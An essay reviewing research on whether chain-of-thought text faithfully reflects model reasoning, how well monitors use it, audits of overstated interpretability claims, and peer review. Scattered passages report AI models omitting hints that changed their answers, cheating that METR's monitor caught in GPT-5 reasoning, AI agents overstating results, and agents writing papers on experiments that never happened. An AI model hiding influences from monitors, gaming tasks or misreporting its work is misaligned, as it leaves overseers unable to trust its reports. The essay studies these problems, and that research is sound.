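A chain of thought is incomplete if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this doesn't make it unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out much of what influenced the model. When they ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the switched answers came without a mention of the hint. They then applied other tests to the chains of thought that had failed. Replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal from the model's parameters changed the answer.

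They also measured whether the hint acted through the text. They gave the model the question without the hint, but with the chain of thought it had written when the hint was present:

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the chain of thought the model wrote without the hint, and c_h is the one it wrote with the hint. None of the c_h texts in this analysis mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three tasks.

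This is good evidence that the model didn't just add these texts after settling on an answer. But the flawed argument for B in the earlier example would give the same result, because it would push the model towards B even without the professor's note. Anyone who read only that argument would still be wrong about why the model chose B. The experiment shows that a text can pass a test of dependence but fail the hint test, and it doesn't contradict the hint test's finding.

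Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the professor. It was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They interpret the rise with more samples as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint every time but the text mentions it only sometimes. But an independent 13% chance of a mention in each text would also produce an 89% chance of at least one in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra samples hardly helped, which would also happen if the chance per text were close to zero. In any case, a user normally sees only one chain of thought.

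Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their model for detecting mentions performed poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated the tests of dependence on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Whether the text helps a monitor

People who supervise AI systems may not need a complete account of what influenced an answer. If a chain of thought includes a plan to copy the expected results from a file instead of solving the problem, a monitor can catch the cheating even if the text omits other influences.

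METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied whether an automated monitor could tell when a model used clues to answer questions it couldn't otherwise have answered. It reported in August 2025 that when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). A clue that takes several steps to use has to appear in the working, whereas a professor's opinion can change an answer without any written reasoning. METR also reported that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

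Other work supports METR's explanation. Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answers depended most on its written reasoning for algebra problems, which it often got wrong without that reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also notes in its literature review that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This finding offers little reassurance about influences simple enough to work without written reasoning, which are the kind most hint tests use.

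Even when the text contains the relevant information, a monitor may not use it correctly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, their verdicts matched the human labels in 42% of cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a text could cause a memory overflow. All three judges accepted the claim, which is wrong because the functions involved stop at the first null character.

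In the same study, removing a direction linked to identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. Li and colleagues treat this as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, and conclude that showing a text is faithful doesn't show that it is useful to a monitor, or vice versa. The distinction is sound, but this experiment only partly demonstrates it. The difference from random directions was borderline (p = 0.051), and judging whether an analysis is correct takes programming knowledge that even a perfectly faithful text wouldn't supply.

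Their second case had the opposite result. A monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's hint had changed from those it hadn't, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. However, a rule based only on the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so this doesn't show that the chain of thought helped. Gema and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that adding the chain of thought helped GPT-5.6-Luna detect that an answer followed the user's preference when the preference was in the user's message, but gave no detectable benefit when the preference came from a tool.

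Researchers don't yet use "faithfulness" and "monitorability" consistently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) changes the input, checks whether the influence on the answer is detectable in the text, and calls the result monitorability. *CRoS*, from the same month, uses much the same procedure but calls the result faithfulness. The first paper instead measures faithfulness by how well the text helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, so the two papers' faithfulness results describe different properties.

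### Looking for the cue inside the model

If a post hoc explanation omits the real cause of an answer, the model may have ignored that cause while writing the explanation, or used it without naming it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) examined activations to try to find out which.

The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying an expert had concluded that a particular answer was right. The named answer was always wrong. Each model answered with and without this sentence, then completed the prompt "Why did you choose (X)? Because".

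| Model | Increase in choosing the named answer | Explanations that attribute the answer to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the cue had a weaker effect on answers, and at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to it. The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert. Even so, the explanations almost never cited the cue, though it determined most of the answers.

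For the internal test, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the activations that tracked which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, they accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation on questions outside the fitting data. Eftekharizadeh then erased the activations' component along the fitted direction. This shifted the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation by 0.28% of the shift that changing the expert's named answer would cause, the largest effect in the study. The effect was tiny but statistically clear, and it exceeded the effect of a random direction with the same statistical profile as the activations.

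In a second control, Eftekharizadeh repeated the fitting with scrambled option labels, so the resulting direction no longer tracked which option the expert had named. Erasing this direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the cue's apparent influence could come from the fitting and erasing procedure. The control therefore failed the study's rule, fixed before the final test, that it had to reproduce less than half of the effect, with the whole confidence interval below that limit. If the random direction had been the only control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation draws on the cue. Adebayo and colleagues had applied a similar idea to saliency maps by training a network on shuffled labels.

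The scrambled control isn't a perfect match, because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fitting compares. But Eftekharizadeh got a similar result from patching, which copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run. The explanation shifted by 0.194 when the copied run had contained the same cue and by 0.189 when it had contained a different one, so nearly all of the shift came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of its cue.

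One result met the study's standard. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component along the direction with its value under a different cue moved the prediction by about 0.05% of the natural shift, and the scrambled and random controls moved it much less. However, an audit found that this replacement had changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random one, so the larger effect may reflect a larger change. The model may also have responded to the expert's disagreement with the answer under discussion rather than to which option the expert named. That answer stayed the same while the expert's choice changed, so the expert agreed with it in one version and disagreed in the other. Eftekharizadeh reports that the result passed, describes both problems, and leaves the standard unchanged.

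The conclusion for the other three models is that causal use of the cue is "not established". A failed control removes the support for saying that the explanations use the cue, but it doesn't show that they ignore it. The experiment edited only one direction at one position in one layer, and the expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could have picked up the cue through other positions or layers. The model might also represent the cue in a form that a single direction can't capture.

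### Reassurance and alarm

Many papers treat a chain of thought as an explanation without testing it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 in medical AI and 17 of 27 in autonomous systems. Showing that a model's answer depends on its chain of thought wouldn't justify that claim. For example, a doctor may read a chain of thought to learn what a diagnosis is based on. The diagnosis can depend on every sentence of the text even if the text omits the referral note that steered the model toward that diagnosis.

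"Unfaithful" can mislead in the opposite direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 25% means that it mentioned a planted hint in about a quarter of the answers that the hint had changed. The study scored only those answers, and it counted missing mentions, not false statements, so the score doesn't show that the model's reasoning is unfaithful three-quarters of the time. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects to this kind of conclusion and points out how often researchers cite the same two 2023 papers, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues.

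*Lie to Me* makes a claim stronger than its evidence in its text as well as its title. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence internally and "systematically suppress this acknowledgment in their outputs". But the chain of thought is also model output, and a final answer that gives a choice and a brief justification may leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns the hint. To support "suppress", the study would need to show that final answers omit acknowledgements of hints more often than other reasons of similar importance.

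## How often the wording exceeds the evidence

Most of the papers discussed so far are well known, and later researchers had reasons to re-examine them, so we can't tell from these papers how common their faults are. Two groups tried to measure this in 2026. In February, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of individual claims with the methods behind them. In May, Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims need. Both groups published their counts in position papers, to support a proposed change of practice.

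### Coding claims by level

Joshi and colleagues studied 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals. The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and include conference papers, workshop papers and preprints. Under human supervision, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and gave each one two codes based on Pearl's levels.

The method level is the strongest kind of conclusion that the experiment can support. Probing and inspecting attention weights are at level 1 (association), while ablation, patching and steering are at level 2 (intervention). Level 3 requires something like a test of necessity or a proof that the mechanism is unique. The claim level depends on the wording. "Correlates with" and "is decodable from" are at level 1, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" at level 2, and "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" at level 3. The gap between them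 is

gap = max(0, claim level − method level)

The sentences below are examples from the coding instructions, paired here with typical methods.

| Sentence | Method | Method level | Claim level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sentiment information is linearly decodable from layer 6" | Probe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "The model encodes subject-verb agreement in this subspace" | Probe | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "Ablating these heads degrades performance" | Ablation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
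| "These heads perform the IOI task" | Patching | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The wording exceeded the evidence in 99 of 185 claims (53.5%). Of these, 76 were one level too strong and 23 were two levels too strong. The wording of the other 86 claims did not exceed the evidence. One further claim was left out because it came from a conceptual analysis and had no method level.

The wording exceeded the evidence about as often in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), which suggests a habit of the field more than a lack of room for qualifications in abstracts. Circuit discovery papers had the highest average rate (0.64) and applied papers the lowest (0.35), but these averages come from only 16 and 7 papers. The figure for papers that locate knowledge (0.50) comes from three.

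The breakdown by method shows how much the result depends on the definition of level 3. It lists 36 claims based on observation and 150 based on intervention, which leaves none at level 3. Any sentence with a level 3 verb therefore had a gap, whatever the experiment found. By the same counts, observational claims had gaps more often, at least 23 of 36 (64%) compared with at most 76 of 150 (51%) for interventional claims.

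Level 3 also covers more than Pearl's counterfactuals about particular cases. The phrase "the circuit" may suggest that no other circuit would do, which is a claim about uniqueness. Elsewhere in their paper, Joshi and colleagues treat the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a failure to rule out rival explanations and say explicitly that it isn't a mismatch of levels. But in their coding scheme, they count it as a gap of one level.

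### How reliable the 53.5% is

Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods, not at random, so the rate may not hold for the whole field. Their 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 63%, but it accounts only for which papers were in the sample, not for the choice of coder, which made a larger difference.

As a check on the coding, seven language models coded the same 186 claims using the same instructions. One was Claude Opus 4.5 again, this time with a single fixed prompt instead of an interactive session with human oversight.

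| Model | Claims with a gap | Mean method level | Mean claim level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% | 1.69 | 2.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 1.67 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% | 1.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% | 1.73 | 2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 1.78 | 2.54 |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% | 1.77 | 2.56 |

The seven rates average 51%, so "roughly half" fairly describes the middle of the range. But the highest rate is nearly twice the lowest, and Claude Opus 4.5's own rate was 11.6 percentage points lower than in the original coding. The models differed more about the wording than about the methods. Before seeing the data, Joshi and colleagues set the standard for agreement at a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6. Agreement on the method level met that standard (0.66), but agreement on the claim level fell short (0.56). All seven models agreed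 on the claim level for only 34.4% of the claims.

Even good agreement between the models would have been limited evidence, since they were trained on overlapping text and may share the same biases, as Joshi and colleagues point out. The models also worked from claims that had already been extracted, so their agreement couldn't show whether another coder would have picked the same sentences. When 43 claims were checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the coder had overlooked an intervention and set the method level too low.

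The coding also ignores qualifications. "May encode" gets the same level as "encodes", and a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract is counted as having a gap even if its discussion says that other circuits may exist. Joshi and colleagues did this deliberately to measure what someone who skims the abstract might conclude. Explicit hedges seem to have made little difference, since the coder noted one in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

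Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that findings in mechanistic interpretability are untrustworthy. They didn't measure whether the findings were correct or what the authors meant. For example, one paper they used to calibrate the coding claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was one or two levels too strong. Yet several groups have replicated its findings, and the simple mathematical setting supports strong conclusions. The 53.5% is therefore best understood as one coder's estimate of how often a sentence *could* be read as claiming more than the method behind it can show.

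### Looking for stated assumptions

Lin and Liu coded whole papers. They mainly asked whether a paper that makes a causal claim states the assumptions under which its evidence would identify the cause. For a circuit found by patching, one such assumption would be that no parallel pathway produces the same effect. They also recorded whether the paper used a validation score as causal support without stating such assumptions, for example by arguing that a circuit is the cause of a behaviour because the circuit has a high faithfulness score.

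Lin and Liu began with ten papers chosen to cover the main methods, including ones by Wang, Bricken, Templeton, Makelov and their colleagues. A single coder searched the main texts. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. None contained what Lin and Liu counted as a test that could falsify an assumption, but three had partial checks. Five used a validation score in place of assumptions, three did so with caveats, and two treated scores and assumptions separately. Those two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were mainly about how such validation can fail.

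Some of Lin and Liu's codes are questionable. They put Wang and colleagues among the five papers without caveats, but that paper's abstract acknowledges gaps in the explanation, so the intermediate category seems to fit their definitions better. The circuit in the paper has 26 attention heads, and the paper reports backup heads and tests the circuit for completeness. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. This description is wrong, although the complaint about disclosure stands because Wang and colleagues did not present these as identification assumptions.

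For the larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. None was recorded as having a dedicated section on assumptions. Nineteen used a validation score in place of assumptions when Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders in the paper's favour, and 26 did under a more permissive rule. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders, all three on causal abstraction and two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on the failures of patching had made researchers in that area more careful.

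These coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Abstracts seldom list the sections of the main text, so the coders would probably have recorded no section on identification assumptions even if all 30 papers had contained a full one. Their result therefore supports only the conclusion that no abstract in the sample mentions such a section, and it adds almost nothing to the search of ten main texts.

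Lin and Liu acknowledge that they didn't recode the full texts, and they defend using abstracts because readers see them first. But they also call the absence of dedicated sections a "robust structural finding", which is more than abstracts can show. The finding is probably still true, because none of the ten main texts had such a section, and interpretability researchers have had little reason to adopt a heading that is customary in economics.

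The figures of 19 and 26 are also weaker because the coders read only abstracts. A paper whose abstract reports a faithfulness score and makes a causal claim may discuss its assumptions at length in the methods section. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance), was 0.43 on whether a validation score had replaced assumptions and 0.26 on how fully the paper disclosed them. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the adjudicated codes fell to 0.25 and 0.08.

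Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement about disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly enough for readers to find them. But the coders read only abstracts, and they could also have disagreed because there was too little text to judge or because the definition of "partial" disclosure was vague.

### What the counts measure

The two audits can give opposite verdicts on the same paper. Suppose a researcher patches an attention head and writes that it "mediates" the model's choice of name. Joshi and colleagues would record no gap, because the wording matches the method. Lin and Liu would still object if the paper didn't say why the effect couldn't have come through another pathway. A second researcher might state that assumption, test it and then write that the head "computes" the choice. That paper would do well in Lin and Liu's audit,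 but Joshi and colleagues would record a gap of one level. The two rates therefore shouldn't be added together or treated as confirming each other.

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test the faithfulness of explanations, and 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally. So at least 45% claimed to test faithfulness without claiming to define either term formally.

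The papers may still have defined their tests, because a paper can give an exact formula for a faithfulness score without defining interpretability. The survey recorded only what papers claimed to do, not whether they did it well, and its answers matched a human's in 88% of a sample of 25. It does show that validation terms are routine at these conferences, which neither audit could establish from a few dozen hand-picked papers.

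None of these counts compares interpretability with other fields, so they can't show that its wording is unusually strong. Machine learning as a whole has a similar problem. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) compared the abstracts of 8,485 conference submissions with versions a language model wrote from the same methods and results. The rhetorical strength of the original abstracts rose sharply after 2023, and Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to writing with language models. Language models may also account for some of the strong verbs in recent interpretability papers.

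Judging overstatement is also difficult without Pearl's levels. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 10,641 claims from machine-learning papers between 0 (well supported) and 1 (clearly overstated), based on evidence in the same paper. Two researchers then rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha. The seven models' agreement with one another was 0.56 at the claim level.

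### Are "encodes" and "the circuit" harmless?

The main objection to the count by Joshi and colleagues is that researchers in the field know what these words mean. When they write that a layer "encodes" sentiment, they may mean only that a probe can recover sentiment from it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probing this way, as a standard tool for reading the information encoded in a network. Specialists also know the method's limits. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states in its literature review that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a feature that can be decoded from it.

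Joshi and colleagues accept part of this objection. When they recoded 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell from 53.5% to 47.0%, so they regard 47% to 54% as the robust range. But this range reflects only that one coding decision and is much narrower than the spread between coders. Twelve also seems low, given that the coding scheme treats "encodes", "represents" and "computes" as standard signs of a level 3 claim.

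Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about the word "encodes". Their coding scheme puts it at level 3, but their checklist for authors requires only evidence of association for the claim "X encodes Y". A probe result reported as "encodes" therefore has no gap under the checklist, though it is the coding scheme's typical example of a two-level gap. If the people who designed the scale can read the word both ways, a gap based on it is poor evidence that an author overclaimed.

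The objection is also strong for "the circuit". Wang and colleagues use "a circuit" in their title, so "the circuit" in the text most naturally refers back to the one they found. The phrase is more misleading in later papers that mention "the IOI circuit" without that introduction or use the circuit as ground truth.

The word "encodes" can still mislead readers. A convention prevents misunderstanding only if people use the word consistently, and they use this one for different kinds of evidence. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses it for what a probe can read. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, use it for parts of the activations that change the model's answer when swapped. Someone who sees only "the model encodes the city's country" can't tell which experiment supports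 the claim, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to change how the model uses that information. The objection therefore shows that a high gap rate doesn't establish that false claims are widespread, but it doesn't justify using a word that hides which test the researcher ran.

### Wording that matches the method

Joshi and colleagues name only two of the papers they coded, both as examples of good wording. One is by Chaudhary and Geiger, who tested whether sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small represent a city's country separately from its continent. In one test, they replaced the features for a city's country with those from another city. The model should then name the other city's country but still name the original city's continent.

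"Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small" compares four autoencoders with ordinary neurons and with directions found by distributed alignment search, which is trained for the task. The test was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. At the first layer examined in detail, with the country as the target, average accuracy over the two requirements was 43% to 73% for the autoencoders, 71% for neurons and 94% for the trained directions. The abstract says that autoencoders "struggle to reach the neuron baseline", which describes the test result. It also uses the verb "mediate" for how features relate to knowledge, which fits an intervention. But the body of the paper says that certain subspaces "encode" a city's country, which the coding scheme would put one level too high.

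In the other example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They write that probes "may be a promising misuse mitigation technique" but "fail to generalize" when conditions change, for example from short prompts to long ones. Their new designs handled long prompts better, and the work informed the probes that Google deployed. But they report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These statements are all about how well the probes detect attacks, which is what the experiments measured.

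Both papers could report accuracy without discussing mechanisms, because they asked how well a tool works. A researcher who asks how a model produces an answer has to discuss mechanisms, but can still use more exact verbs. Another paper that Joshi and colleagues used for calibration says that a model "stores" facts in certain components, although its evidence comes from causal tracing and editing. Elsewhere, it says that the components mediate the model's factual predictions, which those experiments can support.

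## How peer review affects the claims

Many papers in both audits had gone through peer review, in which independent researchers read a submission and recommend whether to accept it. Reviewers who notice that a claim exceeds its evidence can ask for another experiment or weaker wording. How well this works depends on what the venue asks them to judge, what they can check, and whether strong wording impresses them.

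### What venues ask reviewers to judge

ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, both ask reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported, but ICML made the question less prominent in 2026. Its 2025 review form had a separate "Claims and Evidence" block, where reviewers had to say whether the evidence was clear and convincing and, if not, which claims were problematic and why. They also had to specify which proofs and experimental designs they had checked. The 2026 form has no such block. Reviewers rate soundness from 1 to 4, alongside presentation, significance and originality, and support for the claims is one of several things to consider under soundness. They have to justify a rating only if it is 1 or 2, so a reviewer who finds a paper mostly sound can give it a 3 without identifying the claims that go beyond the evidence.

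In NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), the question about claims comes under "quality", and the main-track guidelines for NeurIPS (2026) keep it there.

To earn a high overall score, a paper needs impact as well as well-supported claims. At NeurIPS in 2025, an "accept" required a technically solid paper with high impact on at least one area of AI, or moderate-to-high impact on several. ICML used almost the same definition in 2026, though it also told reviewers to assess soundness and impact separately. If a researcher has shown that ablating some attention heads lowers a model's performance, writing that these heads "are the mechanism" makes the result sound more important, and importance counts towards the review score. The scoring rules therefore create an incentive to overstate results, but they aren't evidence that authors respond to it.

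Both conferences tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, but authors can write a frank limitations section and still leave a strong claim in the abstract. Neither conference's review form includes a specific instruction to compare the limitations section with the abstract.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) calls the match between claims and evidence "the most important criterion" in its *Acceptance Criteria*, which explain that authors can close a gap by running more experiments or by reducing their claims. Reviewers answer yes or no to whether the evidence supports the claims, explain their answer, and mark each change they request as critical or optional. Because the possible decisions include "Accept with minor revision", a reviewer could recommend acceptance on condition that the authors replace "encodes" with "is decodable from".

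TMLR's only other criterion is that the paper clearly communicates something that would interest some of the journal's readers. Reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking a novel method or significant results, so authors risk less by making a narrow claim. Showing that TMLR papers are more carefully worded would still require comparing similar papers across venues.

Conference rules also affect papers that correct earlier claims. NeurIPS introduced a category for negative results in 2026, but it requires results to be highly significant and original and to contradict a widely held view. A paper showing that one little-known circuit fails on new prompts would probably not qualify. Critiques of metrics have a better chance in the conference's separate track for evaluations and datasets, which counts auditing and stress-testing an evaluation as contributions in their own right (NeurIPS, 2026).

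### What reviewers can check

Conference reviewers mostly judge the text of the paper. In 2025, neither conference required them to read supplementary material, and NeurIPS mentioned running submitted code only in a security warning that advised reviewers to use an isolated environment. Reviewers can notice from the text that a paper used only a probe but claims that the model "computes" something, or that it reports a score without a random baseline, but they can't tell from the text whether the code does what the paper describes.

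In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tested how much more an evaluator can find by running the code. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a research report, reruns the experiments, and tries the findings on new data or models. They applied it to 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten by replicating published work and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were human researchers' papers with their code repositories. Human evaluators also ran the code and assessed all 30 outputs, using the same yes-or-no checklists as MechEvalAgent.

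| Who found the problem | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Both the human evaluator and MechEvalAgent | 67 |
| Only MechEvalAgent | 51 |
| Only the human evaluator | 20 |

Some of the problems were visible only in the code. One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72. The omission still matters, because the selection could as easily have favoured the circuit. In a human-written repository, the code for two reported analyses was missing. Other problems could be found by careful reading alone. An AI agent replicating the indirect object identification work concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance.

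The figure of 51 probably overstates what people would miss. Three of the paper's authors did all the human evaluation, with one person per output, so a problem counted as missed if that person didn't report it. MechEvalAgent had three attempts at each output, and a failure in any of them counted. Some disagreements also had little to do with whether the science was right. MechEvalAgent often marked code as redundant when an AI agent had copied a block instead of writing a reusable function, but the human evaluators didn't. The evaluators rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own team's system.

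Bai and colleagues also tested versions of the system that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human evaluators fell from over 80% to about 45%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because nobody can tell from a report alone whether its code runs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an audit of automated research systems. On examples constructed for the audit, the auditor's accuracy in detecting flaws was 53.7% with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the files from the research process.

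Reviewers may carefully check a sound experiment and still not see that the explanation drawn from it is incomplete. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. The papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), studied networks that learn group operations (mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third). Wu and colleagues (2025) reconciled the two papers in a common framework and found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had prevented direct comparison of their results.

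Only the second paper's reviewers could have noticed the conflict, since the first paper's reviewers couldn't have known about the second paper. Resolving the conflict took another research project, which is more than a reviewer can do, but the second paper's reviewers could still have asked for wording that presented its account as one that fits the evidence, not as the only one. The case also shows that the field can correct itself, though anyone who relied on either paper before 2025 had only part of the explanation.

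### How reviewers respond to strong wording

Reviewers can improve the evidence without changing the claim. In the Alpaca study, the researchers added the untrained-network control at reviewers' request, but the published paper still makes a causal claim that the evidence doesn't fully support.

ICML, NeurIPS and TMLR publish the reviews of accepted papers, so researchers could compare first drafts, reviews and final wording on a large scale. James and colleagues instead had language models score each claim for overstatement, first from the paper alone and then with a public review as well. Adding the review raised the score by an average of only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose in 51.0% of cases, fell in 32.6% and stayed the same in the rest. Reviewers may seldom comment on overstatement, or the models may already have detected the same problems from the paper alone. The dataset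 excluded papers whose reviewers gave different overall scores.

Larger studies of wording and reviews come from outside machine learning. In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers on Academic Paper Novelty*, Yang and Zhang (2026) analysed 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications* and their published reviews. They measured how much of each introduction promoted the paper's contributions and how many promotional words it used, such as "unique" or "revolutionary". They scored the reviewers' comments on novelty. They also measured novelty independently, by how unusual the combination of journals in each paper's reference list was.

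Among the third of papers with the most unusual references, stronger promotion was associated with more favourable comments on novelty. The relationship was not statistically significant in the other two thirds. Even in the first group, promotion and the control variables together explained only about 1% of the variation in reviewers' scores.

This correlation doesn't show that the wording caused the better comments. Authors with an exciting result may promote it more and also impress reviewers more. A reference list is a crude measure of novelty, so papers in the same third could still differ greatly in novelty. The introductions were the published versions, which authors may have revised after review, though in a check of 50 papers the content related to novelty had mostly stayed the same since the preprint. All the papers had been accepted, so the data can't show whether promotion affects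 the chance of rejection. The reviewers' comments also concerned novelty, not whether the evidence supported the claims.

Yang and Zhang overstate one of their findings. They conclude that too much promotion "backfires" for less novel papers and leads to lower ratings, but in their regressions the estimated effects for those papers are slightly positive and not statistically significant.

In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, rewriting a paper's rhetoric without changing its content changed the scores that AI reviewers gave it. In another experiment, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place, and some AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some of the AI reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. These results may not apply to human reviewers, but they matter for peer review because some reviewers now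 use AI to write their reviews.

### More papers and less attention

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025, and 801 for the 2026 edition, seven months later. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, programme chairs Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) attribute much of this growth to the research community's expansion and think AI tools probably also played a significant role. The share of single-author submissions rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author on six papers.

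The chairs, who are experts in the subject, read hundreds of abstracts and often couldn't tell what an abstract claimed even after reading it three times. Reviewers can't compare a claim with the evidence until they understand the claim. The chairs used software to look for abstracts that seemed AI-written and for invented references, then checked every flagged paper themselves. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or serious citation fabrication. Reviewers still often complained about having to spend time on low-effort AI-generated papers.

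Arditi and colleagues ran papers and reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text reads as AI-generated. Over 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights, the workshop's highest tier, had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged. Papers with a lot of flagged text were much less likely to be accepted, so the review process filtered out many of them. Almost all reviews in 2024 read as human-written, but in 2026 half had at least one flagged passage, and Pangram flagged 17% in full.

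Reviews that seemed AI-written also rated papers that seemed AI-written more highly, with an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 in human-written reviews. The chairs could compare both kinds of review on 24 of these papers, and the reviews that seemed AI-written scored them 1.38 points higher on average.

The second comparison is stronger because both kinds of review concern the same papers. It still doesn't show that using AI raised the scores, since reviewers who use AI to write their reviews may also read less carefully. Pangram detects writing style, so it can't show who ran the experiments or formed the judgement. The analysis didn't measure whether flagged papers overstated their evidence more than others.

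Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such a situation could sustain itself. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted instead of exploring uncertain questions, and let y be the share of reviews that rely on surface signs of quality instead of careful checking. The model describes how much each group gains from the less careful choice:

author's gain = α + βy

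reviewer's gain = γ + κx

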